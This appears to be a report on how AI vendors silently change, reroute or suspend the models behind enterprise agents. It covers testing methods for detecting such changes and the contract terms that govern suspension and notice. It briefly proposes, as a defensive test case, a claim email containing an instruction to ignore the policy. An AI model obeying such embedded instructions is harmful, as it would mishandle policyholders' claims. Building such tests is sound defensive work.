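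Turning on a supplier does not by itself replace the model in the insurer's claims agent. In Copilot Studio, for example, the maker has to select a Claude model. The default setting matters more for who processes the data than for which model the agent uses. Berry found it unclear how Copilot's model selector would distinguish OpenAI models run by OpenAI from those run by Microsoft. Topedia adds that the models run by OpenAI are outside Microsoft's commitments to process data within one country, although the EU Data Boundary covers them with some exceptions. If the insurer has promised policyholders that their data stays in the Netherlands, it should check the supplier setting even if none of its makers has asked for a new model.

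### Declarative agents and GPT-5.2

Customers have less control over declarative agents, which consist mainly of instructions and data sources and run on Microsoft 365 Copilot's own model. In March 2026 Microsoft moved them all to GPT-5.2. In the notice, which itelio's *Copilot extensibility* reproduces, Microsoft told administrators that no controls were changing and that existing settings still applied. Administrators therefore had no new way to refuse or delay the upgrade.

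The notice came almost at the same time as the change. Its first recorded version is dated 13 March in the change history kept by cloudscout.one's *Copilot extensibility* (2026), and the rollout was to begin "around mid-March", two days later if that means 15 March. Varshney (2026) explained the upgrade on Microsoft's blog in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Declarative Agents Are Getting Smarter with GPT‑5.2* on 24 March, when it was already under way.

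Varshney told customers to expect "subtle changes in behavior" in some workflows and recommended checking their five to ten most important prompts. But users within one tenant did not all get the new model at the same time. Two claims handlers could ask the same agent the same question on the same morning and get answers from different models. If the person checking the prompts still had GPT-5.1, the check did not cover GPT-5.2. Varshney's post describes no way to see which model had answered.

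Such upgrades are frequent. Declarative agents had moved to GPT-5.1 only in January, also without administrator changes, according to itelio. Two months earlier, GPT-5 became Copilot's default model. Users could turn it off at first, but cloudscout.one's *GPT-5 becomes the default Copilot model* (2025) records that Microsoft planned to remove that choice later in the rollout. A company that wants to keep a tested model for a few months should build the agent in Copilot Studio, where it can at least select the model.

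### Changes that customers discover afterwards

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun using its own MAI models for some requests in Excel and Outlook, instead of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's figure of tens of thousands of requests a week, a small share of Microsoft's total, and notes that the company declined to comment. In *Microsoft quietly swaps the AI inside Excel and Outlook*, Office Watch complained that Microsoft had never told customers about the change.

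Microsoft later confirmed part of the report. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* described the company's model in Excel as "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" and cheaper to run. The company based this on user feedback, and planned similar models for Copilot Chat, Outlook and PowerPoint. The comparison doesn't help much in judging uncommon tasks, and an insurer's actuaries may do a calculation every day that is rare among Excel users as a whole.

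Microsoft has a reasonable case for not announcing every such change. A vendor that sends simple requests to small models and difficult ones to large models may often change which requests go to which model, and administrators would soon ignore a notice about each change. Still, Microsoft could easily have sent a one-time notice that it had replaced another company's model with its own. The reports concern features inside Office applications and don't suggest that Microsoft replaces the models customers select for their own agents in Copilot Studio.

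An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the cause as three unrelated product changes, none of which affected the model or the API. On 4 March, for instance, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium because the screen seemed to freeze during long waits. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which together with other changes made the code worse, and removed it four days later.

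Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't match. Anthropic says that neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Customers on a rented platform have even less information, and the model's name would not have helped them detect these changes. It also wouldn't help them detect a change in a model's safeguards, as happened with Fable 5 when it returned.

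### Salesforce's default mix and its old model names

The insurer's Agentforce chat agent uses Salesforce's default mix of models. Salesforce's list of supported models names only one model in the mix, GPT-4o, which Microsoft retired for most Copilot Studio agents in October 2025. The insurer can't tell from the list which other models its agent uses, or for what. It could choose a different model option for all its agents, or specify a model for one agent in Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents.

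Salesforce reroutes requests for retired models, so software that requests Claude 3.7 Sonnet now gets answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This avoids an outage, but a developer who reads only the code will believe that the software still uses the old model. Google similarly redirected a dated model name in May 2025, so that requests for the 25 March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the 6 May version. A developer quoted Google's announcement of the change in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025).

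Salesforce's list is inconsistent about one of Agentforce's main options, "AWS-Hosted". The option is listed as using Claude Sonnet 4 in one passage, but a table further down the same page includes Sonnet 4 among the rerouted models, with Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement. Most likely Salesforce has not updated the first passage and agents with this option already run on Sonnet 4.6, but the option may work separately from the rerouting. A customer that approved an agent on Sonnet 4 should ask Salesforce which model the agent now runs on.

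The page specifies no minimum notice period. Salesforce announces retirements in monthly release notes, usually with a shutdown date, and advises customers to start switching models as soon as they see one. It also recommends testing each part of an application with the replacement model.

Customers who connect a model from their own account have more control, because their provider, not Salesforce, decides when the model is retired. Salesforce also has an open connector for other models, including ones that customers run themselves. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using that model indefinitely.

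But Salesforce promises this choice only for an agent's custom actions, such as a prompt that drafts a letter. The reasoning engine, which decides what the agent does next, uses the model option selected for Agentforce. The insurer could therefore keep the same model for writing replies while Salesforce changes the model that decides whether a policyholder needs a reply or a human adviser.

### Microsoft's advice against a new risk assessment

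In August 2025 Microsoft advised customers not to carry out a completely new risk assessment when it updates the models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, including those used by agents. The advice appears in *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post by a Microsoft employee, tannerbriggs (2025). According to the post, an update does not affect a customer's compliance, the handling of its data, the surrounding safety systems or the features users see. Microsoft offers documents and help from its account teams to companies whose own rules require a review.

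The argument is sound for some risks. If an update doesn't change storage, access rights or logging, the insurer gains little by assessing them again, and repeating a long assessment every two months could turn it into a formality. But most of these controls don't determine how the agent decides a claim.

| What stays the same, according to Microsoft | Does it keep the agent's behaviour the same? |
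|---|---|
| Retention, legal search and audit logging | No. They preserve a record of what the agent did |
| Storage and protection of customer data | No. A correctly stored claim can still get the wrong decision |
| Customer's settings and configurations | Partly. Access limits still restrict the agent, but a new model may follow the same instructions differently |
| Surrounding safety systems | Partly. They may block harmful text, but a politely worded wrong decision can pass |
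| API behaviour | Partly. Other software can still call the agent, but the answers may differ |

The payment system's limit of €500 per payment would still apply after a model update, but the new model could make ten payments of €500 to the wrong person.

In a later notice, Microsoft warned that responses could vary after the move from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and told customers to test business-critical agents, according to itelio. In the same notice's table of compliance questions, Microsoft answered yes when asked whether the change introduced or significantly modified AI capabilities that interact with customer data.

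One of the post's assurances about data is also out of date. The post told customers that OpenAI was not a subprocessor and that this would stay the same across all model changes, but eleven months later Microsoft announced OpenAI's models as a subprocessor option. The insurer can reasonably skip a full reassessment after a routine update, but each time it should check for new suppliers and locations and retest any agent that spends money or makes decisions about people.

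### A fixed test set

The most useful way to detect a change is to give the agent the same cases repeatedly and compare its decisions. The insurer could take several hundred old claims, remove the personal data, and have experienced claims handlers agree on the correct outcome for each. The set should include awkward cases, such as a bill just over the limit, an unreadable photograph, or an email containing an instruction to ignore the policy.

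The insurer needs to run this set and store the results before it hears of any replacement. After a forced migration it can't query the old model, so without those results it has nothing to compare the new model's answers with. For a declarative agent with two days' notice, using existing results is the only practical option. Running the set regularly can also reveal unannounced changes.

The policy documents and the agent's instructions have to stay the same between runs, because editing either may also change the score. The insurer should keep a frozen copy of the documents for testing, and record the date, the instructions and the model name with each result. The test agent also needs a dummy payment system, because successful tests could otherwise send out several hundred real payments.

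Copilot Studio now has tools for much of this work. Its agent evaluations became generally available in March 2026, according to *What's new in Copilot Studio*. Customers can supply their own cases and reference answers, test multi-turn conversations, and start runs automatically through Power Automate, Microsoft's automation service. Where possible, the insurer should score a case by an exact fact, such as whether the agent approved €340. If another AI model grades the answers, a change in the grading model can look like a change in the agent.

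### Comparing tool calls

An agent's written answer may look the same even when there has been an important change in what the agent did. Suppose the old model looks up the policy, checks for earlier claims and then orders the payment. The new model writes an equally polite letter and orders the same payment but doesn't check for earlier claims. A test that compares only letters and amounts would miss this, and the insurer might notice only when someone claims twice for the same pipe.

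For each test claim, the insurer should therefore record:

- which tools the agent called, and in what order
- the details it sent, such as the amount and the bank account
- how often it repeated a call that had failed
- whether it passed the case to a person

Some differences will be harmless. Two lookups may work just as well in the opposite order, so the insurer should decide in advance which steps are compulsory. It can then count skipped checks and unexpected payments as failures, and have a person review any change in order.

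With this comparison, a customer would probably have found the attachment fault in Rovo quickly. A handful of test cases could have shown that the agent no longer opened the files, before anyone had to judge the quality of its summaries.

### How many test claims are enough?

Five or ten prompts can expose an agent that has stopped working, but not a moderate decline. Suppose the claims agent handled 95% of claims correctly with the old model and handles 90% with the new one. Its error rate has doubled, but it still has about a 35% chance of handling ten test claims without a mistake (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

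To detect this decline reliably, the insurer needs about 430 trials for each version. The calculation rests on two choices. A significance level of 5% means that if the two versions were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the decline is real, the test will find it 80% of the time. For these choices statistical tables give the values 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of trials per version is:

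`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 431`

The first part grows if the insurer wants fewer mistakes from the test. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance. The last part is the square of the decline, so small declines take many trials to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 80% would take only about 73 trials per version. With 50 trials per version, the insurer would detect the fall to 90% only about one time in six.

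Testing both versions on the same claims can reduce the number of claims needed. Suppose 7% of claims go wrong only with the new model and 2% only with the old one. The overall decline is still five points, but a paired test would need only about 280 claims, each run on both versions. The reduction depends on how often the two versions fail on the same claims, which the insurer learns only from its first comparison.

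Each trial should use a different claim where possible. Running 43 claims ten times each also produces 430 results, but the agent may make the same mistake on one claim all ten times. Repetition shows how consistent the agent is on those 43 claims, but it reveals little about how the agent handles other claims.

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the versions are equally good. If both versions succeed on 95% of 430 claims, the true difference could still be almost three percentage points in either direction. The insurer has to decide how large a decline it can accept. Three points may not matter for drafting letters, but if the errors are refusals of valid claims, the insurer may want a larger test, or a claims handler who checks each refusal during the first weeks.

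### Statistical tests on the agent's answers

Another method that needs no correct answers compares two collections of text and calculates whether they could plausibly come from the same model. Most research on this method concerns companies that sell access to one model and secretly supply a cheaper one, but a customer can use the idea to look for an unannounced change.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced an early version. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test, then measures how similar the answers are. In one variant, two answers are more similar if they have the same characters or words in the same positions. The test combines these similarities into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

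`MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B`

If A and B come from the same model, an answer from A should resemble those in B about as much as it resembles the others in A, so the distance is close to zero. To find out whether a larger distance is due to chance, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the distance again. Suppose that only three of 1,000 such splits give a distance at least as large as the original. The probability of getting such a distance by chance is then about 0.3%, which is good evidence of a change.

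A later study, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found serious weaknesses in the method when it tested subtler substitutions, including compressed copies of a model and services that sent only some requests to a substitute. For compressed copies of smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%. Since its false alarm rate was also 5%, it was often no better than guessing. The study also found that the same model could produce quite different answers on different providers' software, which can set off a false alarm.

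Another method, by Zhu and colleagues, uses more information. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the tester runs a trusted copy of the model, typically generates 100 answers per prompt, and checks where the service's answer ranks among the probabilities the trusted copy assigns. If both models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. An insurer that rents Claude or GPT can't use this method because it has no copy of its own and so no access to those probabilities.

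Newer research covers cases closer to the insurer's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) deals with relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models. Its method records a "fingerprint" of each model from reference answers, then compares the relay with it. The experiments used 16 models from 10 families, including Claude and GPT, and covered substitutes from the same family, the kind of change Microsoft made between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. They also tested estimates of the share of requests a relay had sent to a substitute. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (November 2026) proposes a way to check reasoning effort without a trusted reference. In principle, this could help with a change like the one in Claude Code, where the model's identity was not the problem.

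The insurer has no trusted copy of its agent, but it can use its own stored answers as the reference. If this month's answers differ from last month's, something has changed, possibly the model, the platform's instructions or a document the agent reads. The difference doesn't show whether the agent got worse, because a new date format could cause an alarm. The insurer should use this test to decide when to run its full set of claims.

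Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% significance level would raise two or three a year even if nothing changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would cut that to about one every twenty years, but the test would miss more small changes.

### Does Salesforce allow its customers to run these tests?

Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement*, last updated on 1 June 2026, forbids customers to access the company's services "for purposes of monitoring their availability, performance or functionality". Read literally, this could prohibit the insurer from testing every week whether its Agentforce chat agent still answers correctly.

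The rest of the sentence supports a narrower reading. It continues "or for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", and "other" suggests that Salesforce had benchmarking and competition in mind throughout. The detailed usage restrictions later in the agreement include bans on copying the service or using it to build a competing product, but do not mention customers who test their own agents.

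Salesforce's technical advice also fits the narrower reading. In its list of supported models, Salesforce tells customers to test each part of their application when a model changes, which they can't do without accessing the service. However, the agreement defines "Documentation" as certain compliance documents and the usage guides available through Salesforce's help site or after signing in. The list is on a separate developer site, so the insurer can't be certain that Salesforce's advice counts as permission under the contract.

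The agreement therefore probably allows the insurer to test whether its own agent gives policyholders correct answers, especially before a model change that Salesforce has announced. Sending requests every minute to measure response times is much closer to what the agreement forbids. The statistical tests are harder to classify because they check whether Salesforce has changed its service, which looks more like monitoring functionality than checking the insurer's own instructions does. Publishing a comparison of Agentforce with Copilot Studio would probably count as benchmarking.

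The insurer should ask Salesforce to confirm in writing that customers may test and monitor their own agents, including on a schedule and after unannounced changes. Until Salesforce answers, the insurer can learn a good deal from records it already keeps for other reasons, such as complaints, reopened cases and the share of chats in which policyholders ask for a person.

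## What contracts say about suspension, notice and change

Under their standard contracts, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI can each suspend a customer without warning in some circumstances. None of them promises to compensate the customer for lost work or to keep a particular model available. Customers can ask for better terms, but small ones will probably have to protect themselves in other ways.

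The Dutch insurer has a contract with Salesforce for its chat agent and another with Microsoft for its claims agent. It deals directly with Anthropic or OpenAI only if it opens its own account, for example to connect a model of its choice to Agentforce.

### Salesforce's power to suspend

Clause 3.3 of Salesforce's Main Services Agreement of 1 June 2026 allows Salesforce to suspend its services immediately if the customer or its users break the rules on use and, in Salesforce's judgment, the breach threatens the security, integrity or availability of its services. Salesforce promises "commercially reasonable efforts under the circumstances" to give the customer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. During an attack, the customer could get an email minutes before the suspension, or no warning at all.

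A customer can easily meet the first condition, a breach of the rules, because the rules include Salesforce's documentation, its use policies, the law, and the terms of every outside application the customer connects. The second condition gives the customer real protection, because Salesforce can't use this clause to suspend services over a breach that poses no threat. But Salesforce has no duty to suspend the faulty agent first. Read literally, the clause would let it suspend everything the insurer buys from Salesforce, including its customer records, over a faulty chat agent.

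Salesforce sends such notices to the customer's designated system administrator, and an emailed notice takes effect the day it is sent (12.10). The insurer should designate a shared mailbox that someone checks even at weekends.

Two more clauses deal with outside applications. Under 3.5, a customer must promptly remove or disable an application once it learns that the application violates the law, someone's rights or Salesforce's use policy. If the customer doesn't, or if Salesforce expects the violation to recur, Salesforce may disable the application, the Salesforce service it works with, or both. Under 4.2, Salesforce may withdraw an integration, without a refund or credit, when the outside application is no longer available or no longer works with the service "in a manner acceptable to" Salesforce.

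A model the insurer connects from its own account seems to fit the agreement's definition of an outside application. If the model's developer withdrew it, the insurer would still owe Salesforce the full fee. The models Salesforce supplies by default are probably part of its own service, because under the agreement outside applications from other sources "will be identifiable as such".

Salesforce has wider grounds for suspending access to Slack, its workplace messaging service. It may suspend or terminate access if it believes that a customer or the customer's users are doing something illegal or repeatedly present a credible risk of harm. Employees who reach an agent through Slack would then be unable to reach it that way.

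### A use policy that can change overnight

Under its AI use policy of 5 August 2025, Salesforce (2025) can also change the rules its customers must follow by posting a new version, which takes effect at once. Any violation of the policy counts as a material breach of the main agreement.

The policy already restricts what an insurer can do with an agent. If an automated process leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, a person must make the final decision and consider more than the AI's recommendation. An agent that refused large claims without human review would probably break this rule. The insurer must also be able to explain the AI's role to the people affected. The policy also forbids individual advice that a licensed professional would normally give, unless a qualified person reviews it. The chat agent can explain the excess on a home insurance policy, but it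 should not tell a policyholder which investment product to buy.

If a new version forbade something the agent does, the insurer would normally have time to adapt. Breaking the new rule would not by itself threaten Salesforce's systems, so the insurer could expect the 30 days the agreement allows to correct a material breach before termination (11.3).

### Unpaid bills, termination and liability at Salesforce

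An unpaid bill can also stop an agent. Salesforce may suspend services when a charge is 30 days overdue, or 10 days for a credit card (5.4). It must first give at least 10 days' notice, unless the customer's card or direct debit payment failed. The charge can be owed under "this or any other agreement for services", so an unpaid invoice for another Salesforce product could stop the chat agent. Salesforce will not suspend a customer that disputes the charge reasonably and in good faith and cooperates to resolve the matter (5.5). The insurer should therefore put any objection in writing before the due date.

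Fees are non-refundable and based on subscriptions, not use (5.1). If Salesforce ends the agreement because of the customer's breach, the customer owes the fees for the rest of the term. If the customer ends it because of Salesforce's breach, Salesforce refunds the prepaid fees for the remaining period (11.4).

Salesforce warrants that its services will work materially as documented and that it won't materially reduce their overall functionality (8.2). But the customer's only remedy is to terminate and collect that refund, and it can do so only if Salesforce hasn't corrected the breach within 30 days of written notice. A customer that lost a service for 19 days would have it back before those 30 days ended. Salesforce can also update its documentation, so the warranty is a weak defence against gradual change.

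If Salesforce is liable, clause 10 limits the total to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. It also excludes lost profits, business interruption and "cover", the extra cost of buying a replacement elsewhere.

German customers get better terms in the same document. Salesforce's liability to them is unlimited for gross negligence, and they may claim damages for defects it is responsible for (12.13). A Dutch customer gets the general terms, which are governed by English law and send disputes to the London courts. A vendor will evidently accept more liability when a country's law requires it.

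### What Microsoft's customers need to check

Microsoft's terms are harder to piece together. The customer agreement contains the general terms, the Product Terms add rules for particular products, and the service level agreement covers uptime and credits. Microsoft (2026) issues the Product Terms by date and purchasing program, so two companies with the same agent may have different terms. The edition of 1 May 2026 for customers with a Microsoft Customer Agreement runs to almost 180 pages.

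In a 2024 version of its Product Terms for online services, Microsoft promises that the terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription will stay the same until the subscription ends. However, new features may come with new terms, and Microsoft could argue that a new model supplier counts as a new feature. The promise also covers only the contract's wording, so an insurer can be moved between three different models in a year under the same terms.

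A Microsoft notice takes effect when the company makes it available, even if only on a website, whereas Anthropic's formal notices take effect on receipt. If the insurer's deadline to opt out of something runs from a Microsoft notice, it can start before the administrator has seen the notice, for example during a holiday.

The Microsoft Customer Agreement lets Microsoft suspend a product if a buyer of academic, government or nonprofit licences doesn't qualify for them. That could affect a charity but not the insurer. Under an older version of the agreement, Microsoft accepts no responsibility or liability for other companies' products, which are covered by their publishers' terms. This may matter for a model offered under its developer's own terms, as Fable 5 was in Copilot, but not for most Claude models there.

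The insurer should look up four things in the documents that apply to its own purchase:

- the general grounds for suspension, and the notice Microsoft must give
- whether Microsoft must limit a suspension to the agent or service at fault
- whether the uptime promise covers Copilot Studio agents and the outside models they use
- whether government orders and failures at a model developer count as downtime

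### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give the company the broadest grounds for suspension in the three contracts. Under clause I.3, Anthropic may suspend all or part of its services if it reasonably believes that the services are at risk, that the customer is breaking the rules, or that the law forbids it to provide them. It may also suspend them if they would become materially more expensive to provide, or if a supplier cuts it off. A rise in the price of computing power could therefore justify suspension even if the customer had done nothing wrong.

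Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension but doesn't specify when, so the notice may arrive afterward. It promises reasonable efforts to restore access as soon as possible once the cause is gone. It accepts no liability for any consequences of a suspension, so the fee-based cap in its general liability clause matters little in that case.

These terms were already in force when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. *Unilateral Suspension Right*, from ConductAtlas, which monitors online terms, quotes the same grounds from a copy saved in May 2026. In October the terms were still dated 17 June 2025, which suggests that Anthropic did not rewrite them after the shutdown. ConductAtlas counts this type of clause on 250 of 343 platforms, but its examples include a company's right to cancel a membership with reasonable notice, so suspension rights as broad as Anthropic's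 are probably less common.

A customer may end the Anthropic contract at any time, for any reason, which makes leaving easier than under the Salesforce agreement. Anthropic may also end it for any reason with 30 days' notice (I.2), or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to provide the service. An insurer with its own Claude account could therefore have a month or less to move elsewhere.

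A formal dispute would take too long to restore service. The parties must spend up to 45 days trying to settle informally before either can start arbitration, which for European customers takes place in Dublin. A customer can ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime, but it would need a right to continued service, which clause I.3 severely limits.

Changes to Anthropic's terms take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately if it makes them in response to a change in the law. Anthropic says it emails customers about these changes. In the terms, Anthropic does not promise notice before it replaces or retires a model.

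### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI promises customers a little more in its Services Agreement of May 2025. If one user breaks the rules or causes a security emergency, OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and may suspend the account itself if the customer doesn't act promptly (8.1). It may suspend the whole service if the law or a security emergency requires it, or if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies (8.2). In all these cases it promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer beforehand, although it can skip the notice where reasonably necessary. It also promises to try to keep an emergency suspension narrow, and to help restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. Overdue fees are a separate ground for suspension.

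Clause 2.3 comes closest to a right over model changes. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. An insurer can't build a set of test claims in that time, so the right mainly helps insurers that already have test results to compare. OpenAI also makes the first decision on whether an update is a material reduction, so a new model that scores higher on average but handles Dutch insurance letters worse might never lead to a notice.

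A customer that leaves without terminating "for cause" also immediately owes any unpaid part of its minimum spending commitment (11.3). It is unclear whether leaving after a reduction counts as termination for cause, so a customer with a large commitment should settle this before signing.

OpenAI has since replaced this version with one dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas quotes the same five-day window and rule on non-refundable fees from the new text. Its AI-generated summary describes the third ground for suspension as preventing harm, which could be wider than a security emergency. Customers can check the wording of that clause in their own copy.

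| | Salesforce | Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Breach that threatens its services (3.3); unpaid fees (5.4) | Ineligibility for special licences; other grounds in the customer's own agreement | Risk or attack; breach; law; higher costs; a supplier's suspension (I.3); unpaid fees (H.3) | Law; breach; security emergency (8.2); unpaid fees (6.2) |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts beforehand; 10 days for most unpaid bills | Check the agreement; electronic notice counts once available | Reasonable efforts, no set time | Reasonable efforts beforehand, unless urgent |
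| Reach | "The Services", with no duty to limit it | Check the agreement | Any part or all | Efforts to keep it narrow in an emergency |
| Liability | Up to 12 months' fees; no business interruption | Check the agreement | None for a suspension | Up to 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
| Refund | None, unless the customer terminates for breach | Check the agreement | No refund clause; fees mostly follow use | None, with limited exceptions |
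| Notice of model change | None in the main agreement | Terms stay fixed during a subscription, but models may change | None in the commercial terms | Only if an update materially reduces functionality |

### Nineteen days under a 99.9% uptime promise

Many vendors promise a monthly uptime percentage and credit part of the fee if they miss it. In its main agreement, Salesforce promises no percentage, only commercially reasonable efforts to keep the service available around the clock. Clause 2.1 excludes interruptions outside Salesforce's reasonable control, such as an "act of government".

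A generic promise of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, because the month has 43,200 minutes. Fable 5 was away for 19 days, or 27,360 minutes. That would use up the permitted downtime of almost 53 years. If all 19 days fell in one month, the uptime would be:

`(43,200 − 27,360) ÷ 43,200 ≈ 36.7%`

If the contract doesn't count outages caused by government orders as downtime, the vendor's monthly report could show 100% uptime for a model that worked on 11 days out of 30.

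Removing the exclusion is of limited help to the customer because contracts usually cap the credit. If the insurer pays €9,000 a month, or €300 a day, and the cap is 25% of the monthly fee, the largest possible credit is €2,250, which covers seven and a half days.

| Contract term | Money back after 19 days |
|---|---|
| Uptime promise that excludes government orders | €0 |
| Same promise without the exclusion | €2,250 |
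| Fees stop after the fifth day | €4,200 |
| Fees stop from the start | €5,700 |

The customer also needs to know how the vendor measures availability. The vendor may still count its service as available if the platform is working but the model behind the agent is gone. If a substitute model answers every request, there is no downtime, even if the agent now makes twice as many mistakes.

In a July 2026 Terms.Law commentary, the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov argues that standard software contracts handle government orders badly because they were written for negligence and natural disasters. That is less true of the vendor contracts discussed here, which already address such orders, mostly in the vendor's favour. Salesforce's contract names acts of government, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's both list legal requirements as a ground for suspension.

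If a government ordered a model developer to withdraw a model, a Salesforce customer could still argue that the interruption wasn't beyond Salesforce's reasonable control, because Salesforce might have been able to send the requests to another developer's model. The clause doesn't settle how hard Salesforce must try to avoid an interruption.

### How the clauses add up

If an agent is suspended, the insurer may owe its own clients money that it can't recover from any supplier. Suppose a bank sells the insurer's household policies, and the insurer has promised the bank to decide small claims within three working days or pay €25 for each late one. A government order then stops the model behind the claims agent. Claims handlers take over, but 40 claims a day miss the deadline. After 19 days the insurer owes the bank €19,000.

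The customer would have little chance of recovering this money. If it rented the model directly from Anthropic, clause I.3 would rule out liability. If it used a platform on Salesforce's terms, the exception for acts of government would probably apply, and the exclusion of business interruption would block the claim even if Salesforce were at fault. The platform vendor may also have little chance of recovering money from the model developer, depending on their private agreement.

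An order like the one in June could also put the insurer in breach of contract. Salesforce's customers must not let anyone use its services in violation of US export law (12.1), so if the order covered a model inside Agentforce, the insurer could be responsible for stopping its Dutch employees from using it.

Tokmakov recommends matching the two sets of promises, so that whatever excuses the supplier also excuses the company towards its own clients. The insurer could add suspensions by a supplier to the exceptions in its contract with the bank. The bank may reasonably refuse, since the insurer chose the supplier and could have kept enough claims handlers. A fair compromise would excuse late decisions for the first few days, while the insurer moves the work to people. This won't work with policyholders, because their rights depend on insurance and consumer law as well as the contract.

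Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends limiting such an exception by excusing a supplier for someone else's failure only if the supplier reports the failure promptly, limits the damage where it reasonably can, continues the unaffected work and shows that the failure was the cause. The law firm is writing about integrators, companies that build agents for others, but its reasoning also fits platform vendors. Under a clause like this, a platform vendor would not be excused merely because the model developer had failed.

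### Terms to ask for

The figures in this table are starting points for negotiation, not market standards.

| Request | Vendor's likely objection | Middle position |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | A warning may alert an attacker, or the law may forbid it | Advance notice except in emergencies; written reasons within 24 hours where lawful |
| Suspension of one agent before the whole tenant | The source of the problem may be unclear | The narrowest stop that works; a wider one only while necessary |
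| Named contact and review route | Staff are expensive, and safety decisions can't wait | Stop first, then a decision by a second reviewer within two working days |
| Notice and deferral of model changes | The model developer sets the date | 60 days' notice where possible and one 30-day deferral, except for security faults |
| Approved substitute | No two models behave alike | A list the customer has tested; if none is available, the agent stops |
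| Data export during suspension | The account may be in a thief's hands | Read-only export to a verified contact within three working days |
| Fee relief | The vendor still has costs and may not be at fault | No damages, but fees stop after five days |
| Right to leave after a set number of days | Discounts assume a full term | Exit with a partial refund after 15 days, unless the customer caused the suspension |

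A customer can support several of these requests by citing terms that vendors already accept. OpenAI's promise to keep emergency suspensions narrow is a good precedent to show Salesforce or Anthropic. Microsoft gave Copilot Studio customers a 30-day deferral when it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it would struggle to argue that deferral is impossible. The insurer has already had this deferral once and would be asking Microsoft to make it a contractual right.

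In April 2026, a company lost more than 60 Claude accounts and could appeal only through an online form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation was a false alarm, probably by an automated system. This is one customer's experience, told largely from its side, but a person with authority could correct a false alarm like this in an hour. The contract should therefore name a contact, by role and telephone number because an individual may leave.

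For model changes, the insurer should ask for the new model's name and enough time with both versions to compare them. Because Salesforce restricts monitoring, the insurer should also get written permission to run its tests. Mayer Brown suggests a right to move elsewhere if a third party's terms, prices, functionality, security or model performance change materially. It also advises agreeing on who can suspend an agent, reduce its authority or return to an earlier version.

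Tokmakov recommends that the contract define the service by what it does, such as sorting claims to an agreed standard, rather than by a model's name. If the contract promises only a named model and that model becomes illegal to supply, the vendor may owe nothing. He also wants the contract to set a minimum quality for any substitute. He considers substitution terms the most valuable terms a customer could have had in June, but gives no examples of companies they saved. The insurer should limit substitutes to models it has tested, so that the vendor can't switch to any model it likes.

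Salesforce promises to make a customer's data available on request within 30 days after the agreement ends (2.2), but its agreement provides no separate right of export during a suspension. European customers can also use a switching process, which requires two months' notice and normally another 30 days for export (12.18). Neither option helps a claims handler who needs the previous day's chats immediately. The contract should cover the export of instructions, logs and configurations as well as customer records, and the insurer should test the export before it needs it.

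Under Tokmakov's compromise, a suspension required by law earns the customer no service credits, but it counts towards the customer's right to end the contract and stops the fees after a certain time. This is fair to both sides, because the vendor isn't penalised for obeying the law and the customer doesn't pay for weeks without service.

The number of days matters because a Fable 5 customer with a 15-day limit could have left on 27 June, four days before the model returned, while one with a 30-day limit could not have left at all. A short limit does not hurt a customer that decides to stay, and it gives the vendor a reason to keep the customer informed.

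### Making the new terms count

Negotiated terms need to go in Salesforce's order form, which prevails over the main agreement if the two conflict. Anything the customer adds to its own purchase order is void (12.3). A promise made in a sales meeting or a product announcement doesn't count, because the customer agrees that its purchase doesn't depend on future features or public comments about them (3.1). If the insurer is buying Agentforce because Salesforce has promised a better emergency stop, the order form should describe that stop.

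By contrast, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, take priority over the customer's agreement if the two conflict. A customer that negotiates a special suspension clause should therefore add that the clause prevails over the service terms, including later versions. Anthropic accepts individual changes to its terms only in writing, signed by both parties (M.3).

### What small customers can realistically get

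A large buyer can get a vendor to change its terms. In the US government's version of the OpenAI agreement, approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI gives up the right to suspend the service for late payment or for breaches of the agreement or its policies. It may suspend the service only when the law or a security emergency requires it, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. OpenAI also promises a partial refund if it discontinues a service the customer has bought, and must keep performing the contract during a dispute.

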